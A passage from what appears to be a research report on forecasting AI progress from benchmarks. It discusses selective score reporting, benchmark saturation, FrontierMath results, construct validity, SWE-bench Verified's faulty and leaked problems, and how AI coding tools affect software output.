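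With such records, a forecaster could see whether a new high score came from a better method or a larger budget. But the records would not fully solve the problem of benchmarks A and B, because a list of the resources each published system used leaves out the teams that tried and published nothing. Many of these resources are also hard to define. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that the line between data and knowledge is unclear, and that labelling data could count as either data or human labour.

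### When companies choose which scores to publish

The community study and Koch and colleagues describe a period when many groups published papers and competed on public leaderboards. Private companies now make more than 90 percent of notable AI models, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports from Stanford's latest AI Index. The finding that technology giants help set records has probably become truer since 2021, but the importance of partnerships with universities is less certain.

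Companies now announce many of their results in blog posts and press releases. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) identified 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 percent appeared in the releases of only one developer, and 38.5 percent appeared in only one release. A few were widely used, including GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions) and AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition). Twenty-seven of the releases highlighted no benchmarks.

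This is compatible with the concentration that Koch and colleagues found, although the two findings look like opposites. A Gini coefficient is also high when a few tests are popular and a long tail of others is hardly used. Koch and colleagues excluded datasets used only by their creators, so their data lacked the far end of that tail.

The 63.2 percent also does not measure how often companies hide bad results. The 139 releases include models for images, audio and video, which need different tests from chatbots. Baack and colleagues also left out model cards, the more technical documents that accompany many releases, so a score missing from an announcement may have been available elsewhere. They think the highlighted benchmarks probably do not reflect all of a company's internal tests, but their data cannot show which scores the company held back.

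Suppose a company tests a new model on ten benchmarks and finds gains over its predecessor of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 3, 2, 0, −1 and −3 points. The average gain is 3.6 points. If the company publishes only the five best results, the average becomes 7, and a forecaster who uses it will expect progress at almost twice the true rate.

Selective reporting does less harm to the curve of record scores on a single benchmark, because omitting a score below the record doesn't change the curve. But it hides near misses, which forecasters need to distinguish a technical barrier from a loss of interest. If companies stop reporting a benchmark altogether, its curve goes flat for reasons that may have little to do with their models' capabilities.

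Companies' choices also affect which abilities forecasters can follow. Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks in the 2025 data include mathematics, and three test coding. The ten include all six that Baack and colleagues classify under reasoning and knowledge. Developers often label the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, sometimes in two releases from the same company. An average of the scores in these announcements would therefore weight mathematics heavily, even if developers labeled the benchmarks as tests of other abilities.

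People in industry increasingly write the benchmarks too. Of the people who wrote highlighted benchmarks released in 2025, 49.3 percent worked in industry and 33.0 percent in academia. For the benchmarks that Western developers highlighted, the industry share was 64.5 percent.

Forecasters are better off in one respect than they were in 2020, when raising a record usually meant building a system for that particular benchmark. Outside testers can now run an existing general-purpose model on an old or neglected test. This can fill the gaps that developers leave, provided that the model is publicly available and someone pays for the computation. Developers' effort still influences the result, because they may have trained the model on problems much like those in a prominent test and ignored an obscure one. Outside testing also depends on what the testers choose to measure, and much of the recent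 data that forecasters use comes from a single programme at METR.

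## Saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks

Outside testing can extend a benchmark's record, but the record is of little use once the leading models all score about the same. In a study of 60 benchmarks presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Akhtar and colleagues tried to define when a benchmark reaches that point and to find properties that make some benchmarks reach it sooner than others.

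### Saturation, stagnation and human level

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are so close that chance could explain the differences, and those scores are near the highest that seems achievable. If the top scores are that close to each other but well below the achievable maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new training method or tool may separate the models again.

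Ott and colleagues use "stagnation" for a record that stops rising over time, whereas Akhtar and colleagues compare models at a single date. These approaches can give different results when competition is close. Suppose the best score on a test climbs from 60 to 79 percent in a year, and five companies release models that all score between 78 and 79 percent. The five models are nearly indistinguishable on the test, but the record is rising quickly. A forecaster who took the close scores as a sign that progress had ended would be wrong.

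Neither condition refers to human performance. Human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and a test can remain useful after models surpass them. If experts average 70 percent and the five best models score between 75 and 92 percent, a large enough test can still rank those models.

### An index built from five scores

To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the scores of the first- and fifth-placed models, s₁ and s₅, and compare the gap between them with its standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the gap:

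SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here m is the number of items the formula counts. S lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Saturation is very high when S is at least 0.9, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

By default, m is the square root of the number of items in the test, n, rather than n itself. The 60 benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the researchers did not want the largest ones to look unsaturated merely because of their size. The choice has a large effect, for example, on a test of 1,000 items where the best model scores 92 percent and the fifth 90 percent.

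| Items counted (m) | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 (square root of 1,000) | 7.2 points | 0.28 | 0.93 | Very high |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.56 | 0.09 | Low |

The same test with the same five models can therefore count as either very highly saturated or hardly saturated at all. When Akhtar and colleagues switched from the square root of the number of items to the full number, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3 percent) stayed in the same category. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. The ranking was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two orders. The index is thus more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for judging whether a given benchmark is saturated.

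Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, shows how much the default formula exaggerates noise. The first and fifth models were 11.4 points apart. The default formula gives a standard error of 9.3 points, so the gap falls short of the 1.96 standard errors that the usual 95 percent test requires. Counting all 2,500 questions reduces the standard error to about 1.3 points, which makes the gap almost nine standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues put the benchmark in the low-saturation category and say that it separates models well. Their verdict is sensible, but at the default setting it conflicts with their own criterion for calling models statistically alike.

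The index also leaves out half of the definition. Reliable estimates of a benchmark's true ceiling are rare, so the researchers use the best observed score instead, which automatically puts every leading model at the ceiling. LiveBench, whose creators update its questions to keep them out of training data, gets an S of 0.99 although the top models score only about 79 percent on it. The researchers describe this case as stagnation.

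### How the 60 benchmarks were chosen

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 model cards and technical reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, and had clear scoring rules and reasonably current leaderboards. A search of highly cited papers added two candidates. To test their hypotheses, they then looked for more benchmarks of kinds that were scarce in the sample, such as multilingual ones. Twenty-three researchers recorded the benchmarks' properties, and a second person reviewed each entry.

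The sample therefore represents well-known tests that developers kept using, and it leaves out most of the one-off benchmarks that Baack and colleagues counted.

Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation, including 14 in the very high category. Counting more items always lowers S, so using the full size of each test could only reduce the total of 29. That total also includes stagnated benchmarks such as LiveBench, so a forecaster can't treat it as the number of tests that models have nearly completed.

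### Which benchmarks saturate

The researchers tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate faster.

| Expected to saturate faster | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | Higher saturation, but the English-only tests were 16 months older on average |
| Synthetic or hybrid tests, compared with human-written ones | Several types of authorship | Expert-written tests less saturated at similar ages; fully synthetic tests also low, but recent |
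| Closed-ended tests, such as multiple choice | 28 closed-ended, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more widely used tests | Ages from 1 to 114 months | A weak link with age, none with citations once age is taken into account |
| Tests built from templates | 14 templated, 46 others | No significant difference |

Test designers often keep questions private so that they don't leak into training data. Akhtar and colleagues reject the hypothesis that this delays saturation, but they have only four private benchmarks, so a single one changes the group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points. If keeping questions private delayed saturation considerably, the study would probably not detect it. The comparison of answer formats uses larger groups, of 28 and 31 benchmarks, but their saturation rates would still have to differ by about 25 points to reach conventional significance.

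The raw trend with age was not statistically significant either. Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those older than 60 months. The high figure for young benchmarks is probably more useful for forecasting, because anyone who plans to follow a popular new test for several years has to allow for a substantial chance that it will stop distinguishing between the leading models.

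Age and test-set size were consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers put all the properties into one regression. They suggest that developers repeatedly optimize their models against older tests until the scores converge, but acknowledge that their data do not establish this mechanism. A simpler possibility is that older tests are easier because people wrote them to challenge weaker models. The regression does not include a measure of difficulty, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

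The finding that larger tests are less saturated is partly a product of the formula. The same top scores of 92 and 90 percent give an S of 0.98 for a test with 100 items and 0.46 for one with 100,000. Larger tests reduce noise, so the advice to build them is sound, but the regression adds little independent support for it.

Expert authorship is the study's most promising safeguard against saturation. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an expert-written benchmark that had stayed unsaturated for years. Such resistance may not last, since OpenAI reports in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the benchmark.

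### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath, one of the 60 benchmarks, is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its research-level part, Tier 4, had 50 problems at its launch in July 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Two were public, and a model's score depended only on the other 48. Typical FrontierMath problems take a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

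The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at launch was about 5 percent. According to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent in September 2026 and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Results between these dates come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which covers GPT-5 Pro, from the page on the original version, and from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

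| System | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 of 48 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |

Before the last jump in FrontierMath scores, a forecaster could easily have mistaken the limits of the models of the time for the limits of the test. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved just one problem that no other run had solved, so more attempts with the same model had almost stopped helping. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had. The 70 percent estimate was explicitly about those models, and within a year GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly everything in the hardest tier.

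The test also changed. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text in which models read and write) because models were increasingly running out. It reran only a selection of recent, strong models. In June 2026 it released a second version after a review of flawed problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems in Tier 4, which left 41 private ones. Flawed problems lower the highest achievable score, so some of the rise from 38 to 97.6 percent may be due to the repairs.

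That share has an upper limit. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 problems. If all 18 remained after the removals and it also solved all 12 repaired problems, it would have 30 of 41, or 73 percent. Luck and test settings aside, at least 24 points of the increase must have come from a better model.

Changes of this kind also make forecasting questions harder to write. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* is a prediction market on the best result by the end of 2026. If Epoch AI releases an updated version of comparable difficulty, scores on the new version decide the outcome, but somebody must still judge whether the difficulty is comparable.

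### How saturation distorts a forecast

Near a benchmark's maximum score, a steady rate of improvement looks like a slowdown. If each model makes half as many mistakes as the one before, then on a test with 41 problems, mistakes might fall from eight to four, two and one. The score would rise from 80.5 percent to 90.2, 95.1 and 97.6, with gains of about ten, five and two and a half points. The next halving would leave half a mistake, which the test can't measure.

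GPT-6 Astra's score is therefore best treated as a lower bound on its ability. The model solved 40 of these problems, and a much stronger model could improve on that by only one.

The same ceiling hides differences among the top models. If two models score 40 and 41 out of 41, the difference may be only luck, or one model may be far better at problems harder than any in the set. Scales that combine many tests can sometimes still separate such models. In September 2026, Epoch AI's capability index was 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol (Epoch AI, *AI in math*). Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the index was still rising "unabated" in October.

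Small tests do not reliably separate models, even when scores are in the middle of the range. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of one part of the test and 55 percent of the other, a difference that Epoch AI found was not statistically significant.

### Mastered tasks and blunt tests

If a benchmark fairly samples a task and models get nearly all of it right, they have probably mastered the task, and a forecaster can record the date and turn to other tasks. But scores may also bunch together because the test is too small or too coarse to detect remaining differences. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a single average can conceal weaknesses in particular skills, and recommend that benchmark creators report results for subgroups of items and the uncertainty in the scores.

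On Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models score between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, a difference of five problems. S is 0.92, but it would be 0.14 if all 500 problems were counted. Either way, the leading model has only four problems left to gain. Researchers have found signs that the test leaked into training data, so the high scores alone don't establish that the models have mastered this kind of problem. New problems of the same kind would be a better check than more precise scores on the old ones.

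The evidence of mastery is stronger for Tier 4. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems, so its models may have had an unfair advantage. In the original version, Epoch AI withheld 20 of the 48 private problems and their solutions from OpenAI. Even if all seven problems that Epoch AI later removed were among those 20, GPT-6 Astra solved at least 12 of the remaining 13, assuming OpenAI was not given access to more problems in the meantime. GPT-5.4 Pro had also done better on the withheld problems than on the others, which is the opposite of what an advantage from OpenAI's access would produce.

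GPT-6 Astra has mastered research-level problems with definite, checkable answers, so Tier 4 can no longer distinguish between the most capable models. Forecasters now need a different test to measure how quickly AI is improving at mathematics.

### Starting again with a harder test

A replacement test usually measures something slightly different. In May 2026 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued that the next generation of reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four convenient features: using only text, taking little time, being easy to grade, and covering tasks that human experts do better than AI.

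Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces one such replacement, released at the start of September. It has 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their significance and difficulty. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

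A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models solved none. The new test therefore leaves ample room for higher scores, but it can't yet rank the four models that solved none. The saturation index for these scores is 0.78, which is in the high category. The formula uses only how close the scores are, so it can't distinguish a test that is too easy from one that is too hard.

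A forecaster also can't treat the 3 percent on the Erdős test as the next point on the Tier 4 curve. Tier 4 requires an answer, while the Erdős test requires a formal proof, which can be a huge project in itself. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. A low score may therefore reflect the work of formalizing a proof as well as the difficulty of the mathematics.

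The number of problems solved also depends on the budget. Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets, which raised the number of problems GPT-6 Astra had solved at least once from two to five. These attempts brought the total cost to more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so none would have counted under the benchmark's rules.

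## Construct validity in 445 language-model benchmarks

When a harder test replaces a saturated one, forecasters can extend the old trend only if both tests measure the same ability. Psychologists faced this problem decades before AI researchers did. They could not observe intelligence or anxiety directly, so they had to justify treating a test score as evidence of either.

### Kinds of validity

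Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of its members, explains the committee's main innovation, the term "construct validity". The paper gives the example of a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and 0 is none.) That correlation is enough to use the test to predict sweaty palms. But a psychologist who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety must rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. In the example, anxiety is the better explanation because the scores also correlate with ratings of tenseness and with another anxiety scale, but hardly at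 all with social class or career aims.

Campbell and Fiske (1959) named two kinds of validity in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other tests of the same construct, preferably ones that use a different method. It has discriminant validity if it agrees less with tests of other constructs. Their classic example of failure is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts had an average correlation of 0.28 with each other, but 0.36 with three parts of a test of general mental alertness, so the scores gave no reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

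These ideas also apply to AI benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning.

| Kind of validity | Requirement | What it would mean for GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The items fairly sample the tasks of interest | The problems cover the range of grade-school mathematics, in varied wording |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same construct | Models that do well on GSM8K also do well on other mathematics tests |
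| Discriminant | Scores agree less with tests of other constructs | GSM8K scores match other mathematics scores more closely than scores on history trivia |
| Predictive | Scores predict a later or separate outcome | Models with higher GSM8K scores make fewer mistakes when they later do people's household accounts |

A test can have predictive validity even if nobody knows what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but may still use a block test that predicts good work. A forecaster could use a benchmark in the same way, given enough past cases to compare its scores with later outcomes. Most outcomes AI forecasters care about have few or no such cases. Cronbach and Meehl argue that people who must predict behaviour in new situations have to rely on constructs, and AI forecasters are usually in this position.

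### What 29 reviewers found

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well the creators of language-model benchmarks had dealt with these questions. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out clearly unsuitable papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read these and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

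The reviewers answered a standard set of questions about each paper. Two reviewers answered them for each paper in a random sample of 46, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.524 means the two reviewers would agree on about 76 percent of papers. The review's percentages are therefore approximate, and differences of a few points between them mean little.

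Many of the problems started with definitions. Of the 445 papers, 78.2 percent defined what they wanted to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, because the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41 percent of all the papers had a widely agreed definition. If researchers mean different things by "reasoning", a forecaster can't assume that scores from two reasoning benchmarks form a single trend.

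The choice of items can also limit what we can infer from a score. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can handle awkward ones. In 12.3 percent of the papers, researchers took all their items from data that happened to be available, and in another 27.0 percent they did so for some items.

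Some benchmarks also test skills that their creators did not intend to measure. About a fifth (21.1 percent) require answers in a structured format such as JSON, which is difficult for some models. Complicated instructions can lower the scores of weaker models most. Early gains on a benchmark may then come from models learning to follow instructions, even if the ability named in its title has barely changed.

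Just over half of the papers (53.4 percent) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid. About a third (35.2 percent) compared it with other benchmarks for similar phenomena, a first step towards establishing convergent validity, and 31.2 percent compared it with a more realistic setting. Less than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0 percent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so forecasters usually have to work out for themselves whether a small gain could be due to chance.

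These figures describe what researchers did and reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if its creators never argued that it was. The review also gives every paper equal weight, although researchers use a few benchmarks far more than the rest. It relies on conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some that forecasters follow most closely.

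Bean and colleagues' assessment of GSM8K shows that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. They consider the benchmark generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics problems, but are more cautious about saying it measures "logical reasoning". The problems also require reading comprehension, and nobody has separated the two skills. They suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires, as the ADeLe method does. They also note that models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because GSM8K problems had leaked into training data.

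### A statistical test of validity

Convergent and discriminant validity are claims about correlations, so researchers can test them if enough models have taken enough tests. One of the review's co-authors, Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to do this in a master's thesis at Oxford. The starting point is a latent factor model, which psychologists use to infer a few unobserved abilities from many test scores:

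x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores, f is the list of its abilities, and e is the list of errors specific to each test. The matrix L contains the "loadings", which indicate how strongly each test depends on each ability.

Suppose two mathematics tests load on mathematical ability at 0.9 and 0.8, and a history quiz loads on historical knowledge at 0.8. If all variables are standardized and the errors are independent, the two mathematics tests correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If mathematical ability and historical knowledge correlate at 0.25, the first mathematics test and the quiz correlate at 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.18. The gap between these correlations is evidence that the mathematics tests measure something specific to mathematics.

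Language models complicate this approach because larger ones tend to be better at almost everything. If size drives both abilities and raises their correlation to 0.95, the correlation with the history quiz rises to 0.68, and the gap almost disappears. An analyst might then conclude that a single general ability explains all the scores. Kearns cites an earlier study that found an "Artificial General Ability" factor behind many benchmarks, and argues that this factor is mostly a stand-in for model size.

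The thesis therefore combines the factor model with scaling laws, by letting each ability depend on size:

f = w log n + u

Here n is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. The list w contains the effect of size on each ability, and u is the part of each ability that size does not explain. Kearns also replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve:

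score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−α(θ − β)])

The symbol θ stands for ability, β for the difficulty of the test and α for how sharply scores rise with ability. The constant c is the score from random guessing, which is 0.25 on a test with four options per question. On such a test, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 62.5 percent.

Kearns fitted several versions to the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks such as counting objects and detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part that model size predicted. Models that did well on one task therefore tended to do well on others, and size explained only part of this.

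The ordinary factor model, which uses straight lines and no information about size, found one dominant factor that explained 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared. In Kearns's combined model, the three largest factors explained 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns takes this as evidence that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size. But the S-shaped curves, rather than the adjustment for size, seem to have removed it, because the version with those curves and no information about size produced almost the same split, of 41, 37 and 14 percent.

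In a second experiment, Kearns tested prediction by leaving out one task at a time, estimating abilities from the other 18, and using the weakest 80 percent of results on the omitted task to predict the strongest 20 percent. Kearns compared this method with a scaling law based on model size alone and an "observational" scaling law, which summarizes the other scores without allowing for errors specific to each test.

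| Method | Average squared error | Average without the hardest task to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Combined model | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The combined model beat the observational law on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between their average errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70 percent of that difference came from one task, working out when events happened. The thesis's claim of better prediction is therefore weak. The advantage of using other test scores instead of size is much clearer, because both methods that did so had smaller errors than size alone on every task.

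This is encouraging for forecasters who start from measured results, but the experiment did not predict future results. All the tasks were multiple-choice and came from the same collection, and Kearns chose the strong and weak models from the same period. The 4,395 models also included many near-copies. An earlier study of the same leaderboard had reduced 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove them. Kearns named the abilities only after seeing which tasks went together, so the results do not confirm that tests labelled "reasoning" measure one distinct ability.

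### Faulty tests and the meaning of a score

Using a benchmark to forecast a real-world event relies on three premises: that scores reflect the construct, that they will still do so for future models, and that the construct leads to the event. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* argues that a single failed step can undermine the whole inference. Even moderate doubts compound, so a forecaster who gives each premise an independent 80 percent chance of being true should give all three together only about 51 percent.

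SWE-bench Verified gives reason to doubt the premise that scores reflect the construct. It consists of 500 real programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem's description and the project's code, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, three times each, to remove faulty ones. The companies that build leading models then used it widely to report progress.

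The review missed many faults, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Experienced engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests checked fixes for three.

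About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are faulty. If a model fails all of them, their share of its failures grows as its score rises. At a score of 30 percent, they make up 82 of 350 failures, or 23 percent. At 80.9 percent, the record when OpenAI published its audit, they would make up about 86 percent. A forecaster who used the remaining failures to judge how far models still had to go would then mostly be counting errors in the test.

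A defender of the benchmark can reply that a flawed benchmark can still measure progress, because if the same faults affect every model, large differences between models still reflect ability. Research on ImageNet supports this reply. When researchers rebuilt its test set from scratch, the models scored about 11 to 14 percent worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet rankings also held on other image-classification tests.

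The reply works for large differences in the middle of the scale. Faulty tests alone could not easily explain a rise from 20 to 60 percent on SWE-bench Verified. But the reply fails near the top, where a few points can depend on whether a model guesses the name of a function. A forecast of when models will reach 90 or 95 percent on this benchmark is therefore not a forecast of programming ability.

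### Whether scores keep their meaning

A test that measures programming ability well in today's models may not do so in next year's. The problems in SWE-bench Verified and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the problem's identification number.

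GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them referred to a setting introduced in a later version of the software, which the hidden tests required but the description did not clearly request. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the record had risen in the previous six months. OpenAI does not estimate how much of that rise came from exposure, and some of the 31 solutions may have been lucky guesses, but the comparison shows that the effect of exposure could be large enough to produce an apparent trend.

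Suppose each model in a series can solve 60 percent of the programming problems it has never seen and 90 percent of those it saw in training. If the share of the benchmark's problems seen in training grows from 10 to 40 percent over the series, the score rises from 63 to 72 percent without any improvement in programming ability. A forecaster would extrapolate this rise, although it must stop at 90 percent, when the models have seen every problem.

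The best answer to this objection is to keep checking old scores against new problems. If models do equally well on both, the curve still measures what it did before. The new questions modelled on GSM8K exposed a gap between old and new scores. ImageNet also had a gap between its original and rebuilt test sets, but it was smaller for more recent, more accurate models, which suggests that years of work on the benchmark had not made its scores increasingly misleading. ImageNet is only a partial guide to language-model benchmarks, though, because its best-known models did not learn from large collections of web text that might contain the answers.

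Forecasters can also change tests while still measuring the same construct. Cronbach and Meehl describe how the idea of temperature began with objects that felt hot or cold. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with their sense of heat, and thermometers later became the better standard. Similarly, a better programming test could replace SWE-bench Verified if the two agree where the old one still works. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of exposure.

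These checks can only cover models that already exist. A forecaster who extends a curve three years ahead has to assume that someone will keep finding and replacing contaminated or faulty items. A forecast about a construct, such as the ability to fix unfamiliar software, is easier to keep using when the test changes than a forecast about a score, but it is harder to judge whether it came true.

### From capability to finished work

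A model may have an ability without producing the result that a forecaster cares about. In autumn 2025, the best models solved more than 70 percent of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. The two scores are not directly comparable, because freelance work includes much besides programming, but they show that a high benchmark score can be weak evidence of how well a model does paid work in general.

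Scores on the index then rose quickly. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The earlier score of 2.5 percent was therefore a poor guide to what agents could do 13 months later. But the rise doesn't show that any other benchmark predicted it, since general improvements in models could have raised scores on both the index and that benchmark.

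The index scores finished projects but does not measure what happens to them afterwards. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and followed software from the first lines of code to its release. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many people who seem not to use AI tools may be using them privately.

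The tools fall into three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone. The table gives the increase in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
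| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | about 30% |

Coding activity rose by 180 percent and releases by only 30 percent. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the autonomous agents could not publish releases themselves and contribute only to the coding figure. Interactive agents alone show the same pattern, with 109 percent more commits and 20 percent more releases. Most of the gain in releases for interactive agents came from users of Claude Code, while the estimates for two other products were close to zero.

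People also tend to adopt tools when they are about to be busy, which could inflate all these numbers. To check this, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23 percent increase in commits. That is too small to explain the effect of the agents, but it matters more for releases, where the estimated gains are smaller.

Their explanation is that people still have to review code, combine it and decide what to publish. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple model with one automated stage and one human stage, even unlimited output from the automated stage can multiply total output by at most

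(1 − s)^(−σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the automated stage's original share of costs and σ the elasticity. If writing code accounts for half the costs and σ is 0.25, the limit is about 1.26. Total output would rise by no more than 26 percent, however good the models became at writing code.

This is a serious objection to any forecast that equates better coding with more software, but the limit applies only while people do the other stages. An AI system that could also review code and manage releases would remove part of the bottleneck, and Demirer and colleagues say future models may do so. Their main results cover developers up to December 2025, so they don't include the models of 2026. Among early users of Claude Code, the increase in commits grew sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, although this finding rests on only about a month of data.

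Whether a measure of capability is enough depends on what is being forecast. A forecast that AI will be able to complete a certain kind of freelance project needs few further assumptions. A forecast of the number of software releases or of AI companies' revenue also needs assumptions about how quickly organizations change and what customers want. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps were appearing in several app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four marketplaces they examined. Even with a perfect measure of programming ability, predicting this would have required some account of how many new apps people want to use.

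## ADeLe: measuring abilities instead of average scores

Forecasting an ability requires a measure of it that doesn't depend on one test's mix of easy and hard items. In 2017, José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, distinguished task-oriented from ability-oriented evaluation. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does a particular task, such as translating news articles. Ability-oriented evaluation uses results on many items to infer a system's underlying abilities, which should explain and predict how it does on other tasks.

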